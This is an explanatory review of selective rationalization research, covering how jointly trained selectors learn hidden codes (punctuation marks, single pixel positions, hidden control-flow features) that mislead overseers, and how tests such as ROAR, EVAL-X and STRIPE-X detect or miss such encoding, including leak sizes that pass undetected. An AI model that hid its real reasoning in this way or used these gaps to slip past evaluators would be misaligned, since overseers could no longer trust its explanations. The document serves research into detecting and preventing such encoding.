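Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical explanation in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They treat a text as a collection containing the real rationale R and trivial patterns T₁, …, T_n. A pattern is trivial if it is independent of the label Y in the original data. The selector passes on one item, Z, from the collection.

Training tries to choose the Z that has the most mutual information with the label:

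I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If training calculated the difference from the true joint distribution P(Y, Z), every trivial pattern would score zero and R would score highest. But training uses only the pairs that the current selector, g, has produced, so it estimates P(Y, Z | g) and uses that in place of P(Y, Z). Two variables can be independent in the original data and still be associated once g is fixed.

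Suppose we have 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, each containing at least one full stop and one comma. The selector classifies a review's sentiment correctly 90% of the time. It shows a full stop when it classifies the review as positive and a comma when it classifies it as negative.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop shown | 900 | 100 |
| Comma shown | 100 | 900 |

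Every review contains a full stop, so its presence says nothing about the label:

P(positive | contains a full stop) = 1,000/2,000 = 0.5

P(positive | full stop shown, g) = 900/1,000 = 0.9

Uncertainty about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the punctuation mark carries 0.53 bits of information about a property it has no connection to. This information comes from the words that the selector read and then hid. The size of the false correlation depends on the selector's accuracy. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the selector is right with probability a and makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a shown full stop has a predictive value of exactly a. If a is 0.5, the correlation disappears.

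The training objective does not discourage this. A selector that showed real opinions, and led the predictor to the right answer 90% of the time, would have the same prediction error and a higher sparsity penalty. The phrase about the ruby red-amber colour has six words, so its sparsity penalty is 5λ₁ higher than that of one full stop in the middle of a review.

Liu and colleagues describe the effect in causal terms. During training, the pattern shown and the correct label both influence the selector's next parameters, which makes the selector a collider (T → g ← Y). A competing interpretation is that the selector is simply passing the predictor a coded answer. The arithmetic above is the same under either interpretation.

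### The feedback loop

The selector in the example already followed the punctuation rule, but training can produce such a rule from a small chance imbalance. Suppose an untrained selector happens to show the full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The predictor lowers its error by giving "positive" a probability of 0.55 when shown a full stop and 0.45 when shown a comma. For a positive review, the loss is then −ln 0.55 = 0.60 if the selector shows the full stop and −ln 0.45 = 0.80 if it shows the comma. Training therefore pushes the selector to show the full stop more often for positive reviews.

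Once the split reaches 70% to 30%, the predictor becomes more confident and the two losses move to 0.36 and 1.20. The difference between them grows from 0.20 to 0.85, which strengthens the pressure on the selector. The process continues until the split reaches the limit of the selector's ability to judge sentiment, which is 90% in this example.

The selector and predictor can then get stuck. Their average loss is 0.33, excluding penalties. If only the selector switched to showing real opinions, the predictor would do no better than chance, because it has only ever been shown punctuation, and the loss would rise to −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training would therefore steer away from the change, even though a model that used real opinions throughout might be more than 90% accurate.

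*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this interlocking. The predictor overfits to what the selector shows it, which reinforces the selection even when it is poor. *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bad equilibrium in a cooperative game, in which the selector has stopped exploring alternatives. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023), a more powerful selector makes the problem worse because it can learn to exploit the predictor's quirks.

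Through this loop, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of approval. Like the link between tone and relevance in the earlier passages example, this rule holds only for text that the same selector has prepared.

### The beer-aroma experiment

Liu and colleagues illustrate their argument with a review in which a standard model selected only a full stop, but they call this example cherry-picked. In their main experiment, they try to show the effect more systematically, using about 30,000 training reviews labelled for the beer's aroma, half of them positive.

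Liu and colleagues first removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it learned only to show about 10% of each review in a suitable form. They then trained a predictor on these snippets, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on the full reviews. To check whether the snippets contained real opinions, they gave them to the full-review predictor, which scored only about 58%. They concluded that the snippets held little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to use trivial patterns.

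However, the 95% did not carry over to the validation data, which were reviews the predictor had not trained on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they say trivial patterns encourage. The failure seriously weakens the experiment as evidence of a selection-induced correlation. Such a correlation is a property of the selector and the population, so it should survive when the same selector processes new reviews from that population. The punctuation rule in the example would still be right 90% of the time on them.

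Memorisation is a simpler explanation for much of the 95%. The reviews average 144 words, so a snippet has about 14 words. Few snippets of that length occur twice, and a neural network can memorise the label of each one. The selector in this experiment also had no incentive to detect sentiment, so its *a* in the earlier formula was probably close to 0.5, and a false correlation could contribute little.

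The 58% may also be too low. The full-text predictor had never been trained on fragments, so it could have missed opinions in them. In a similar test on appearance, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on random 10% samples of each review, and it reached 66% accuracy. Random snippets therefore seem to contain some sentiment, but far too little for 95% accuracy.

The experiment does show that high training accuracy is no evidence of a good rationale. The hinted models of Yu and colleagues better support the claim that a selector can make an uninformative word predictive on new data, because the models' accuracy held up outside the training set while the quality of their rationales fell.

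### Finding the false correlation by attack

Liu and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from a third network, which they call the attacker. This is another selector, but it chooses words from a review to make the existing predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", the attacker selects a full stop from a negative review and a comma from a positive one. Since every review contains both marks, it can reverse every answer. A predictor that relies on real praise should be harder to fool, because many negative reviews contain none.

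The remedy turns the attack into a training signal. Training alternates between two steps:

- The attacker adjusts its selection to make the predictor choose the wrong label more often.
- The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor must also learn to give equal probabilities to all labels whenever it sees the attacker's words.

In the example, the predictor would now be instructed to treat full stops from negative reviews as uninformative. The selector would then gain less by showing them, which would weaken the feedback loop.

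Against standard models trained on the beer reviews, the attacker succeeded at a very high rate. With the remedy, its success rate was close to 50%. Liu and colleagues then measured how well the selected words matched those that human annotators had marked. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the selector finds most of the marked words and adds few others. The results with about 10% of each review shown were:

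| Reviews and aspect | Standard model | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The remedy also raised the score by 0.9 to 7.6 points in all six tests in which the models showed 20% or 30% of the beer reviews. It improved a stronger model, whose selector and predictor share part of their network, in every text setting, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

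### What the attacks can establish

An attack can succeed even if the predictor did not rely on a trivial pattern, because many reviews are mixed. If a positive review of a beer's appearance also complains about the taste, the attacker can show only the complaint, and a sensible predictor will answer "negative". If 40% of reviews contained a real opinion that conflicts with their label, an attacker could succeed 40% of the time against a predictor that had learned nothing false. The high success rates are therefore an upper limit on how often the predictor relies on trivial patterns, and the true rate could be well below it.

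Liu and colleagues consider mixed reviews, but mainly to ask whether the remedy would damage a healthy model. Let p₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a genuinely positive phrase, and p₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. Suppose the selector shows the phrase whenever it occurs in a positive review, and the attacker shows it whenever it occurs in a negative one. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive then settles at

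(p₁ + p₂/2) / (p₁ + p₂).

This is 0.9 if the shares are 80% and 20%, and 0.75 if they are equal. The remedy makes the predictor less confident but does not reverse its prediction, as long as positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

They also point out a benefit. If the task concerns appearance and the attacker shows complaints about taste, the remedy teaches the predictor to ignore taste. This makes the F1 scores harder to interpret. The annotators marked only words about the relevant aspect, so a model that learned to ignore other aspects would score higher even if it had never used a full stop to signal the label. Part of the gain may come from learning to ignore those aspects.

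The fall in the attacker's success rate to 50% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The remedy trains the predictor to give the labels equal probability whatever this attacker shows it, so successful training would produce an even split regardless of the kind of words the attacker found. Training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test.

The text experiments all used one random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting state and the random choices during its training. Liu and colleagues argue that luck is an unlikely explanation because results improved across 12 combinations of dataset and rationale length. That is a reasonable argument that the remedy helps, although the 12 results are not independent, since several use the same reviews. They provide little evidence of the size of any one gain. The team used five seeds for two graph datasets, where the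 models select nodes instead of words. The remedy raised the average F1 score on these datasets by 1.4 to 3.6 points, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the model without it.

The beer test sets are also imbalanced. The set for appearance contains 923 positive reviews and only 13 negative ones, and the other two are nearly as lopsided. A selector's scores would therefore barely drop if it showed sensible phrases for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. The hotel sets are balanced, with about 100 reviews of each kind, so the gains there deserve more weight.

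No independent group seems to have repeated the aroma experiment. Storek and colleagues reported in 2023 that BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn, which makes an exact replication harder. Their own work gives the experiment some indirect support. During training, they replaced uninformative words in the rationale with random ones so that the predictor could not depend on them, and F1 scores rose by up to 21% in relative terms. The scores were averaged over five seeds and came from other datasets, including film reviews.

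Later work has mostly treated the false correlation as one case of a wider failure. Zhao and colleagues group trivial patterns with correlations that were already in the data, and try to move the model out of any bad equilibrium. They report F1 gains of up to 8.1% over earlier methods on nine real datasets and two synthetic tests. Because they treat the causes together, their results do not show how much damage the selector's own correlations do. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025) argue that earlier remedies had only reduced interlocking.

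### Correlations that were already in the training data

A model can also learn a selection-induced correlation without selecting anything itself, if the way its training data was assembled created one. McMilin (2022) studied a possible case in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*. A person's birth date has almost no connection with their gender. But someone needs a certain level of recognition to have a Wikipedia page, and women's access to the resources behind such recognition has increased over time. Access therefore depends on both date and gender (date → access ← gender), and it influences who enters the dataset. As a result, date and gender are associated among people on Wikipedia, and a language model trained on those pages can learn the association as if it held everywhere.

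McMilin tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in missing words, on sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." Nothing in the sentence indicates gender. The test used 60 sentences for each date, with dates from 1801 to 2001. The models gave female pronouns a higher probability for more recent dates and for countries with greater gender equality. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin's second paper, first released in 2022 and later revised, extended the tests to GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's latest model when McMilin tested it in February 2024. The paper found that model size made relatively little difference.

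The same paper uses a simulation to show that such a correlation does most harm when the input contains no real information about the label. Two independent quantities, W and G, have standard deviations of 5 and 10, and the dataset keeps only cases in which their sum, plus a little noise, exceeds 20. Among these few cases, W and G have a correlation of about −0.7. If the input text reflects only W and the label reflects only G, the text and label are correlated nearly as strongly. If the text also contains real information about G and influences the label, selection only lowers the correlation between text and label from about 0.97 to 0.85.

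McMilin's evidence for the cause is indirect because it comes from the models' answers, not from measuring who was missing from the training data. Writing habits could produce a similar pattern. Older English texts often used "he" for a person of unknown gender, so a text's date may affect its pronouns even if no group was selectively left out of the data.

In principle, someone with the training data could find McMilin's correlation before training by counting how often each pronoun appears with each date. The same approach would miss the punctuation rule. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding false correlations in text classifiers, uses a language model to propose surface patterns from the training texts, each with a rule that is true or false of any given text. Every review in the example contains a full stop, so the rule "contains a full stop" is true of all of them and cannot correlate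 with the label. An auditor would also need the selector's masks to find the correlation.

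## Is the false correlation a collider effect or a hidden message from the selector?

The punctuation rule exists either because selection has linked two unrelated things, as hospital admission linked two diseases, or because the selector is passing the label to the predictor in a hidden message. These explanations have different causal graphs, and a remedy that works for one can fail for the other.

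### Two graphs of the same fault

Liu, Wang and colleagues have published both graphs. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of misleading correlation. One kind, feature correlation, is ordinary confounding and exists before any selection. Reputable brands tend to make beer that both smells and tastes good, so comments about taste predict the rating for smell. In the paper's toy model, the brand, the two comments and the smell rating are each either good or bad. Each comment matches the brand 90% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell comment 90% of the time. If the taste comment is good, the smell comment is good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the smell rating is good with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

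A mask correlation appears only when a selector chooses what to show. Their example is a selector that shows a dash in every negative review and never in a positive one. The comments about smell determine the label, and they also influence whether the selector shows the dash:

dash shown ← comments about smell → label.

The comments are a common cause, so this path is open without any conditioning.

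In 2025, Liu and colleagues instead treated the selector's updated parameters as a collider between the pattern shown and the correct label. This collider can link the pattern and label only in reviews that the selector trained on, because a new review arrives after training and cannot affect the parameters. A punctuation rule would still predict the labels of new reviews, so the link there must come from another path, and the common cause provides one. The 2025 graph may help explain how a selector learns such a rule, but not why the rule works on new reviews.

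The full stop is also a poor example of a collider effect, because every review contains one. Whether the selector shows it depends on the review's sentiment. In the 2025 paper's equations, the trivial pattern instead has two possible values, both unrelated to the label, so it can take part in a real collider effect.

### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case of a hidden message using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained an earlier select-then-predict method, L2X, with different limits on how many pixels it could show the predictor, and kept the smallest limit that left accuracy within five percentage points of a model that saw the whole image. That limit was one pixel, and with it the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with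 97.8% for the full-image model.

One pixel's brightness is very weak evidence of which digit an image contains. Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a separate model that had learned to recognise digits from random subsets of pixels. That model was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits would be.

The L2X predictor did so well because its input also included the pixel's position. A selector can classify the digit itself and then select a pixel in one position for a zero, another for a one, and so on. Identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a choice among 784 positions can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits.

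Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible solution shows at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the training objective penalises every extra feature shown. In their proof, each class has its own one-feature mask. The predictor learns which mask stands for which class, so it is as accurate as it would be with the full input. A solution that shows more features cannot be more accurate and incurs a higher penalty, so more thorough training can make the explanation worse.

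A companion lemma covers labels that the input does not fully determine. The selector then has to encode a probability forecast, which takes more masks. There are 307,721 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels, so a selector limited to two pixels could still encode that many different forecasts.

The lemmas describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. INVASE, another method that trains selector and predictor together, selected roughly the same pixels regardless of the digit. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation when there are many features.

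The graph has the same structure as the one for the dash. The digit's shape determines both the label and which pixel the selector shows. The pixel's own brightness need not play any part.

### Features that decide which other features matter

Joint training can also hide a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin in the blood indicates heart injury, and a heart scan is then the best guide to the patient's risk. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is a control-flow feature, meaning that it determines which other features matter.

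A selector can use the troponin result to choose the appropriate image, then show only that image. The predictor can infer the kind of patient from the kind of image, so showing troponin as well would raise the penalty without improving the prediction. Under Jethani and colleagues' lemma, the optimum leaves out control-flow features whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. An overseer would see a scan for one patient and an X-ray for another, with no sign that a blood test determined which image was shown.

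Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh decided which of the others determined the label. The eleventh feature mattered in every case, but three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases. Under the lemma, they would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training and, for L2X, to limits that left room for an extra feature.

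Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend the argument to features that matter only through the range they fall in. In one example, a business sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector could show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, so that a blank means "warm". The predictor would always be right, but the explanation would mark temperature as unimportant on every warm day, although nothing else affects sales. Since the penalty rewards hiding, the selector does best to hide the temperature on whichever kind of day is more common, which makes the explanation wrong at least half the time. Ellinson and colleagues derive a lower bound on the rate of such errors in a more general setting, and the rates in their experiments were often close to it.

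### Definitions of encoding and leakage

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a single definition for these failures. An explanation has two parts, the mask v, which records which inputs the selector chose, and the values a of those inputs. Let E = 1 mean that the selector chose exactly this mask. The explanation is encoding if, for some set of explanations that has a real chance of occurring,

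P(label | values a, E = 1) ≠ P(label | values a).

A selector encodes when knowing that it chose these inputs helps predict the label beyond what their values already reveal. The values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose them, and the label's probability given those values must depend on whether it did. A selector that always shows the same inputs leaves no doubt, so it cannot encode. A selector that picks between two inputs by coin toss is unpredictable, but its choice gives no information about the label.

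Puli and colleagues describe three types of encoding:

- In position-based encoding, the location of the chosen input gives away the answer. Their example is a selector that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. The single pixels also belong here.
- In prediction-based encoding, the selector shows the input whose value most strongly suggests the answer, even if the answer came from somewhere else. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the verdict on the film is "not great". The selector shows "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a bad review.
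- In marginal encoding, the selector hides a control-flow feature such as troponin and shows only the inputs to which it points.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses "label leakage" for essentially the same fault. It also describes feature leakage, in which knowing which mask the selector chose changes the probabilities of the hidden inputs' values. In the paper's example, the label is the sum of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

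| First bit | Second bit | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First bit is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second bit is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The predictor is always right, although the selector shows only three of the eight bits in the table. Normally, knowing that the first bit is 1 would leave the label equally likely to be 1 or 2. But the selector shows the first bit only when both bits are 1, so the predictor can infer the second bit and the label.

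Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of choosing a mask depends only on the values the mask shows. Changing the label or a hidden input must not change that probability. The selector in the table fails this test, because whether it shows a first bit of 1 depends on the second bit.

The condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues set is stricter than the definition of encoding. Suppose a selector uses a hidden input that is pure noise to decide which of two other inputs to show. The mask then reveals something about the noise but nothing about the label, so there is feature leakage without encoding. Oosterhuis and colleagues want to prevent feature leakage anyway, partly because hidden inputs usually correlate with the label, so a mask that leaks information about them usually leaks information about the label too.

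The condition would also reject some sensible selectors. If a selector shows the first sentence in a review that mentions smell, and that is sentence four, the reader learns that the first three don't mention it. The selector therefore leaks, although the leak may be trivial. Neither definition measures how much the choice of mask changes the label's probability, so a change from 0.70 to 0.71 counts as a failure, just as a change from 0.5 to 1 does.

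### A shared cause, in numbers

Puli and colleagues analyse an example with three independent bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c.

Suppose the predictor sees that a = 1. Without knowing why the selector showed a, it should allow for both values of c. When c is 0, the label depends only on b, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

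P(label = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

But the selector shows a only when c is 1:

P(label = 1 | a = 1, a shown) = 0.9.

This is encoding, and the extra information travels along the path mask ← c → label. There is no collider, because the value of a doesn't affect whether the selector shows it.

Nothing in the graph causes a, so a cannot be a collider. The example still resembles a collider effect in that the mask and the label are independent overall and become associated only when a is held fixed. The path through c is open even when a is not held fixed, but its effects then cancel out. Changing c from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a label of 1 from 0.1 to 0.9 when a = 1 and b = 0, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 when a = 0 and b = 1.

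The figure of 0.9 also reflects a real effect. In every case where the selector shows a, changing a would change the probable label. An overseer would be wrong to assume that a has the same influence in all the other cases, or that a alone explains the answer. Puli and colleagues show how confusing this can be in a noise-free version of the example. With a = 0 and b = 1, changing c switches the explanation from "b is 1" to "a is 0" and also switches the label. An overseer who could see a and b but not c would find no reason for the change.

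### A true collider, in numbers

Now suppose that each of 2,000 reviews has a code number, which is odd or even at random. Half the reviews are positive, and the selector classifies their sentiment correctly 90% of the time. It shows the code only if the code is odd and it classifies the review as positive, or if the code is even and it classifies the review as negative.

| | Code shown | Code hidden |
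|---|---|---|
| Odd, positive | 450 | 50 |
| Odd, negative | 50 | 450 |
| Even, positive | 50 | 450 |
| Even, negative | 450 | 50 |

In the full set, an odd code means nothing, since 500 of the 1,000 reviews with odd codes are positive. Among the reviews whose codes the selector shows, an odd code means a positive review with probability 450/500 = 0.9. Among the others, it means a negative review with the same probability. The graph is

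code number → shown ← selector's judgement ← sentiment → label.

Here, whether a code is shown is a collider, as hospital admission was in Berkson's argument. The code number and the sentiment are unrelated across all the codes and become correlated only among those the selector has shown.

This case also meets the definition of encoding, because being shown raises the probability for an odd code from 0.5 to 0.9. The same is true of any collider effect that links a shown trait to the label. If the two were independent before selection, the label had the same probability for every value of the trait. If they are associated afterwards, that probability differs between values, so selection must have changed it for at least one value. Encoding can also occur without a collider, as the three-bit example shows.

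### Which failures are collider effects?

A collider effect can occur only when selection depends on the value of the shown item and, separately, on something else connected to the label. If the selector would have shown the item whatever its value, there is no collider effect involving that item.

By this test, most of the famous examples are not collider effects. The selector can choose a pixel for its position, regardless of its brightness. It shows a patient's height whatever the height is, and a heart scan whatever the scan reveals. The full stop has only one possible value. In each case the selector's choice and the label share a cause, so "hidden message" is the better description, as long as it doesn't suggest that anyone intended to send one. The ice-cream example has no collider either, because temperature alone decides both what the selector shows and what the business sells.

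Prediction-based encoding does pass the test. The selector shows "terrible" because of what the word means and because it has judged the film to be bad. This is ordinary cherry-picking, as is the selection of matching code numbers. The table of two bits also contains a collider effect. The bits are independent overall, but whenever the selector shows the second bit, the first has the opposite value. The second bit normally helps to predict the sum, but selection erases this real association because the sum is always 1 in these cases.

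### Why the remedy depends on the graph

The natural remedy for a collider effect is to bring back the dropped cases. An overseer who could see all 2,000 code numbers would find that they are unrelated to sentiment. This remedy doesn't work in the three-bit example. Looking at a in every case gives a probability of 0.7, which is correct on average but wrong in each case, since the true probability is 0.9 or 0.5 depending on c. More examples of a would not fix this, because the overseer needs to see c.

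Another approach is to disguise the mask. Ellinson and colleagues fill the gaps with random draws from the data so that the predictor cannot tell which inputs the selector hid. The effect on the two examples, if every hidden input gets a random replacement, is as follows:

| Probability of a label of 1, or of a positive review | Given that a is 1 | Given an odd code |
|---|---|---|
| In all cases | 0.7 | 0.5 |
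| When the selector shows the item | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| When random values fill the gaps | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The disguise removes the hidden message in the bit a and restores the correct figure, but it only weakens the false correlation for the code number. The predictor receives the 500 odd-numbered codes that the selector showed, 450 of them from positive reviews, and about 500 more from the random replacements, half of them attached to positive reviews. In total, about 700 of the 1,000 odd-numbered codes are attached to positive reviews.

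Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as the original data. The code numbers are a counterexample if "leakage" includes any extra information about the label. Half the codes that reach the predictor are odd, as in the original reviews, yet they predict sentiment. If each text had many such traits, the selector could pass on its judgement almost perfectly. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments with random replacements, so training may rarely produce this scheme, but the design does not rule it out.

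The remedy in the 2025 paper, which teaches the predictor to ignore trivial patterns, suits full stops and code numbers but not the bit a, which has a real influence on the label.

Showing the common cause works in both examples. Once the predictor sees c as well as a, knowing why the selector chose a tells it nothing more about the label. Once it sees all the words that express sentiment, it learns nothing more from the code number. The 2023 paper proves this more generally. If the label does not influence the text, the hidden parts of the text carry no further information about the label exactly when the selector has shown all of the label's direct causes.

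The group tested a method based on this theorem by deliberately starting the selector in a state that produced mask correlations. As they made the initial fault stronger, the standard model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, while its F1 score for agreement with human annotators fell from 42.7 to 8.8. With the new method, the F1 score stayed between 61 and 63. These results come from one aspect of the beer reviews, where annotators marked the relevant words. On most real tasks nobody has a list of the label's direct causes, so an overseer cannot simply check whether the selector has shown them all.

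## Which tests expose a misleading selection, and which designs prevent one?

An overseer who has no list of the label's direct causes needs another way to judge a selection. Researchers have developed tests that score a finished selector, and designs that prevent the selector from passing on extra information.

Most of the tests rely on prediction. If the shown words are the real grounds for an answer, a model given only those words should be able to predict it. But the result depends on which model makes the prediction. The predictor trained with the selector may have learned its code, as in the digit experiment, where the predictor was 96% accurate with one pixel. Jethani and colleagues point out that a model trained on complete inputs is no more reliable, because its training included no inputs full of gaps and its answers may be erratic. A new model trained on the selections can learn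 the code again. If it were trained on the full stops and commas from the earlier example, it would soon reach 90% accuracy.

### Testing what the selector left behind

As Puli and colleagues describe them, ROAR ("remove and retrain") and FRESH both test a selector by training a new model on the inputs the selector did not choose. The selector scores best if that model does no better than chance. ROAR replaces the chosen inputs with blanks, whereas FRESH deletes them.

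This approach catches the punctuation rule, because removing a full stop from a review leaves all the opinions in place, and a model can still predict the label from them. It fails when the selector hides a control-flow feature. In the earlier example with three random bits, the label depends on a if c is 1 and on b if c is 0, and the selector shows whichever of a and b is relevant but never shows c. When c is 1, the remainder is b, which is irrelevant, and c, which doesn't help predict the label without a. The new model can only guess, so ROAR and FRESH both give this selector their top score, although it is encoding.

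Puli and colleagues define two standards for such tests. A test weakly detects encoding if no encoding selector can achieve the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one. ROAR and FRESH meet neither standard.

### EVAL-X and random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to stop the evaluating model from learning the code. They train it on inputs with random gaps, where a coin toss decides whether to show each feature. The mask carries no information about the label during this training, so the model can learn only from the values. The score is the average log probability that it gives to the correct label:

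EVAL-X = average of ln P(label | values shown).

For two equally common labels, guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and a score of 0 would mean certainty about every correct label.

Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X is a weak detector. A selector reaches the best score only if the values it shows predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the mask adds no information about the label. But this guarantee offers little protection when the selector may show too few inputs to reach the best score. In the three-bit example, the encoding selector scores −0.44, compared with −0.61 for a non-encoding selector that always shows bit a and −0.69 for one that always shows bit c. If the limit is one bit, choosing the selector with the highest EVAL-X score therefore means choosing one that encodes.

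The scoring rule also matters. The evaluating model gives a label of 1 a probability of 0.7 when it sees that a is 1, while the true probability is 0.9 whenever the selector shows a. Log probability reflects this gap, but accuracy doesn't, because both probabilities lead to the same answer. That answer is right 90% of the time, as often as an answer based on all three bits. When Puli and colleagues used accuracy instead of log probability in simulations, several encoding selectors matched the best possible score.

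### STRIPE-X and the penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues developed, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ.

Here φ is the average mutual information, given the shown values, between the label and whether the selector chose this mask (E = 1). It is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. To estimate φ, Puli and colleagues train a second model to predict from the shown values whether the selector would have chosen this mask. They then measure how much the prediction changes when the model also receives the label. They set the weight α to 20 in all their experiments.

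The three-bit example gives the following scores:

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b counts | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Only whichever of a and b counts | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |

A non-encoding selector cannot score below the level of guessing, which is −0.69 here, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. An overseer can use this threshold without a second selector for comparison.

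Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X is a strong detector if the weight α is large enough, but how large it must be depends on the selectors. In the table, any weight above about 2.5 pushes the encoding selector below the threshold. With a weight of 20, a selector with the same EVAL-X score and a φ below about 0.013 would still pass. A higher weight would catch smaller leaks, but it would also magnify any error in the estimate of φ and could fail a selector that doesn't encode.

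| Test | What it computes | Weak detection | Strong detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | How badly a new model predicts the label after the chosen inputs are blanked out | No | No |
| FRESH | The same, with the chosen inputs deleted | No | No |
| EVAL-X | How well the shown values predict the label for a model trained on random masks | Yes | No |
| STRIPE-X | EVAL-X minus a penalty for information in the choice of mask | Yes | Yes, with a large enough weight |

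These properties depend on perfect probability estimates. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the evaluating model wrongly treats one noise variable as proof that the label is 1 and another as proof that it is 0. A selector could then show whichever noise variable matched the label and get a perfect EVAL-X score.

### Dogs, cats and colours

Puli and colleagues compared the tests on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left show a colour, and the two on the right each show a photograph of a dog or a cat. The label depends on the animal in the upper photograph if the colour is blue, and on the animal in the lower photograph if it is red.

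Five selectors chose patches from these images. Higher scores are better in every column:

| What the selector shows | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the likely label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
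| The patch that most strongly suggests the likely label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the photograph that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the same score as the best honest selector. EVAL-X ranks those two above the honest selector that always shows the lower photograph. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selectors below −0.69.

The margin in the last row is smaller than it should be. With perfect recognition of the animals, φ for this selector would be about 0.22 and its STRIPE-X score about −4.6. The published scores imply an estimated φ of 0.02, so the networks detected roughly a tenth of the leak. The selector would have passed if the estimate had been slightly lower. This was an artificial task with 8,000 training images and a known answer, so the estimate could be further off on real data.

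### REAL-X still encoded

Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X, a selector design, alongside EVAL-X. Its predictor is trained on random masks, so it cannot adapt to the selector's patterns of selection. The selector is then trained to choose the features from which this predictor predicts best.

Puli and colleagues trained REAL-X to show one of the four patches. On every image, it showed the photograph that counted and hid the colour, like the encoding selector in the last row of the table. It did the same in at least 80% of cases in a simulation where it could show one of five inputs. Random masks had stopped the predictor from learning a code, but an overseer still received a photograph with no sign of why it mattered.

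This follows from the limits of EVAL-X, since REAL-X in effect maximises the EVAL-X score. The task was also unfair because it allowed only one patch, and an honest account of the label needs both a colour and a photograph.

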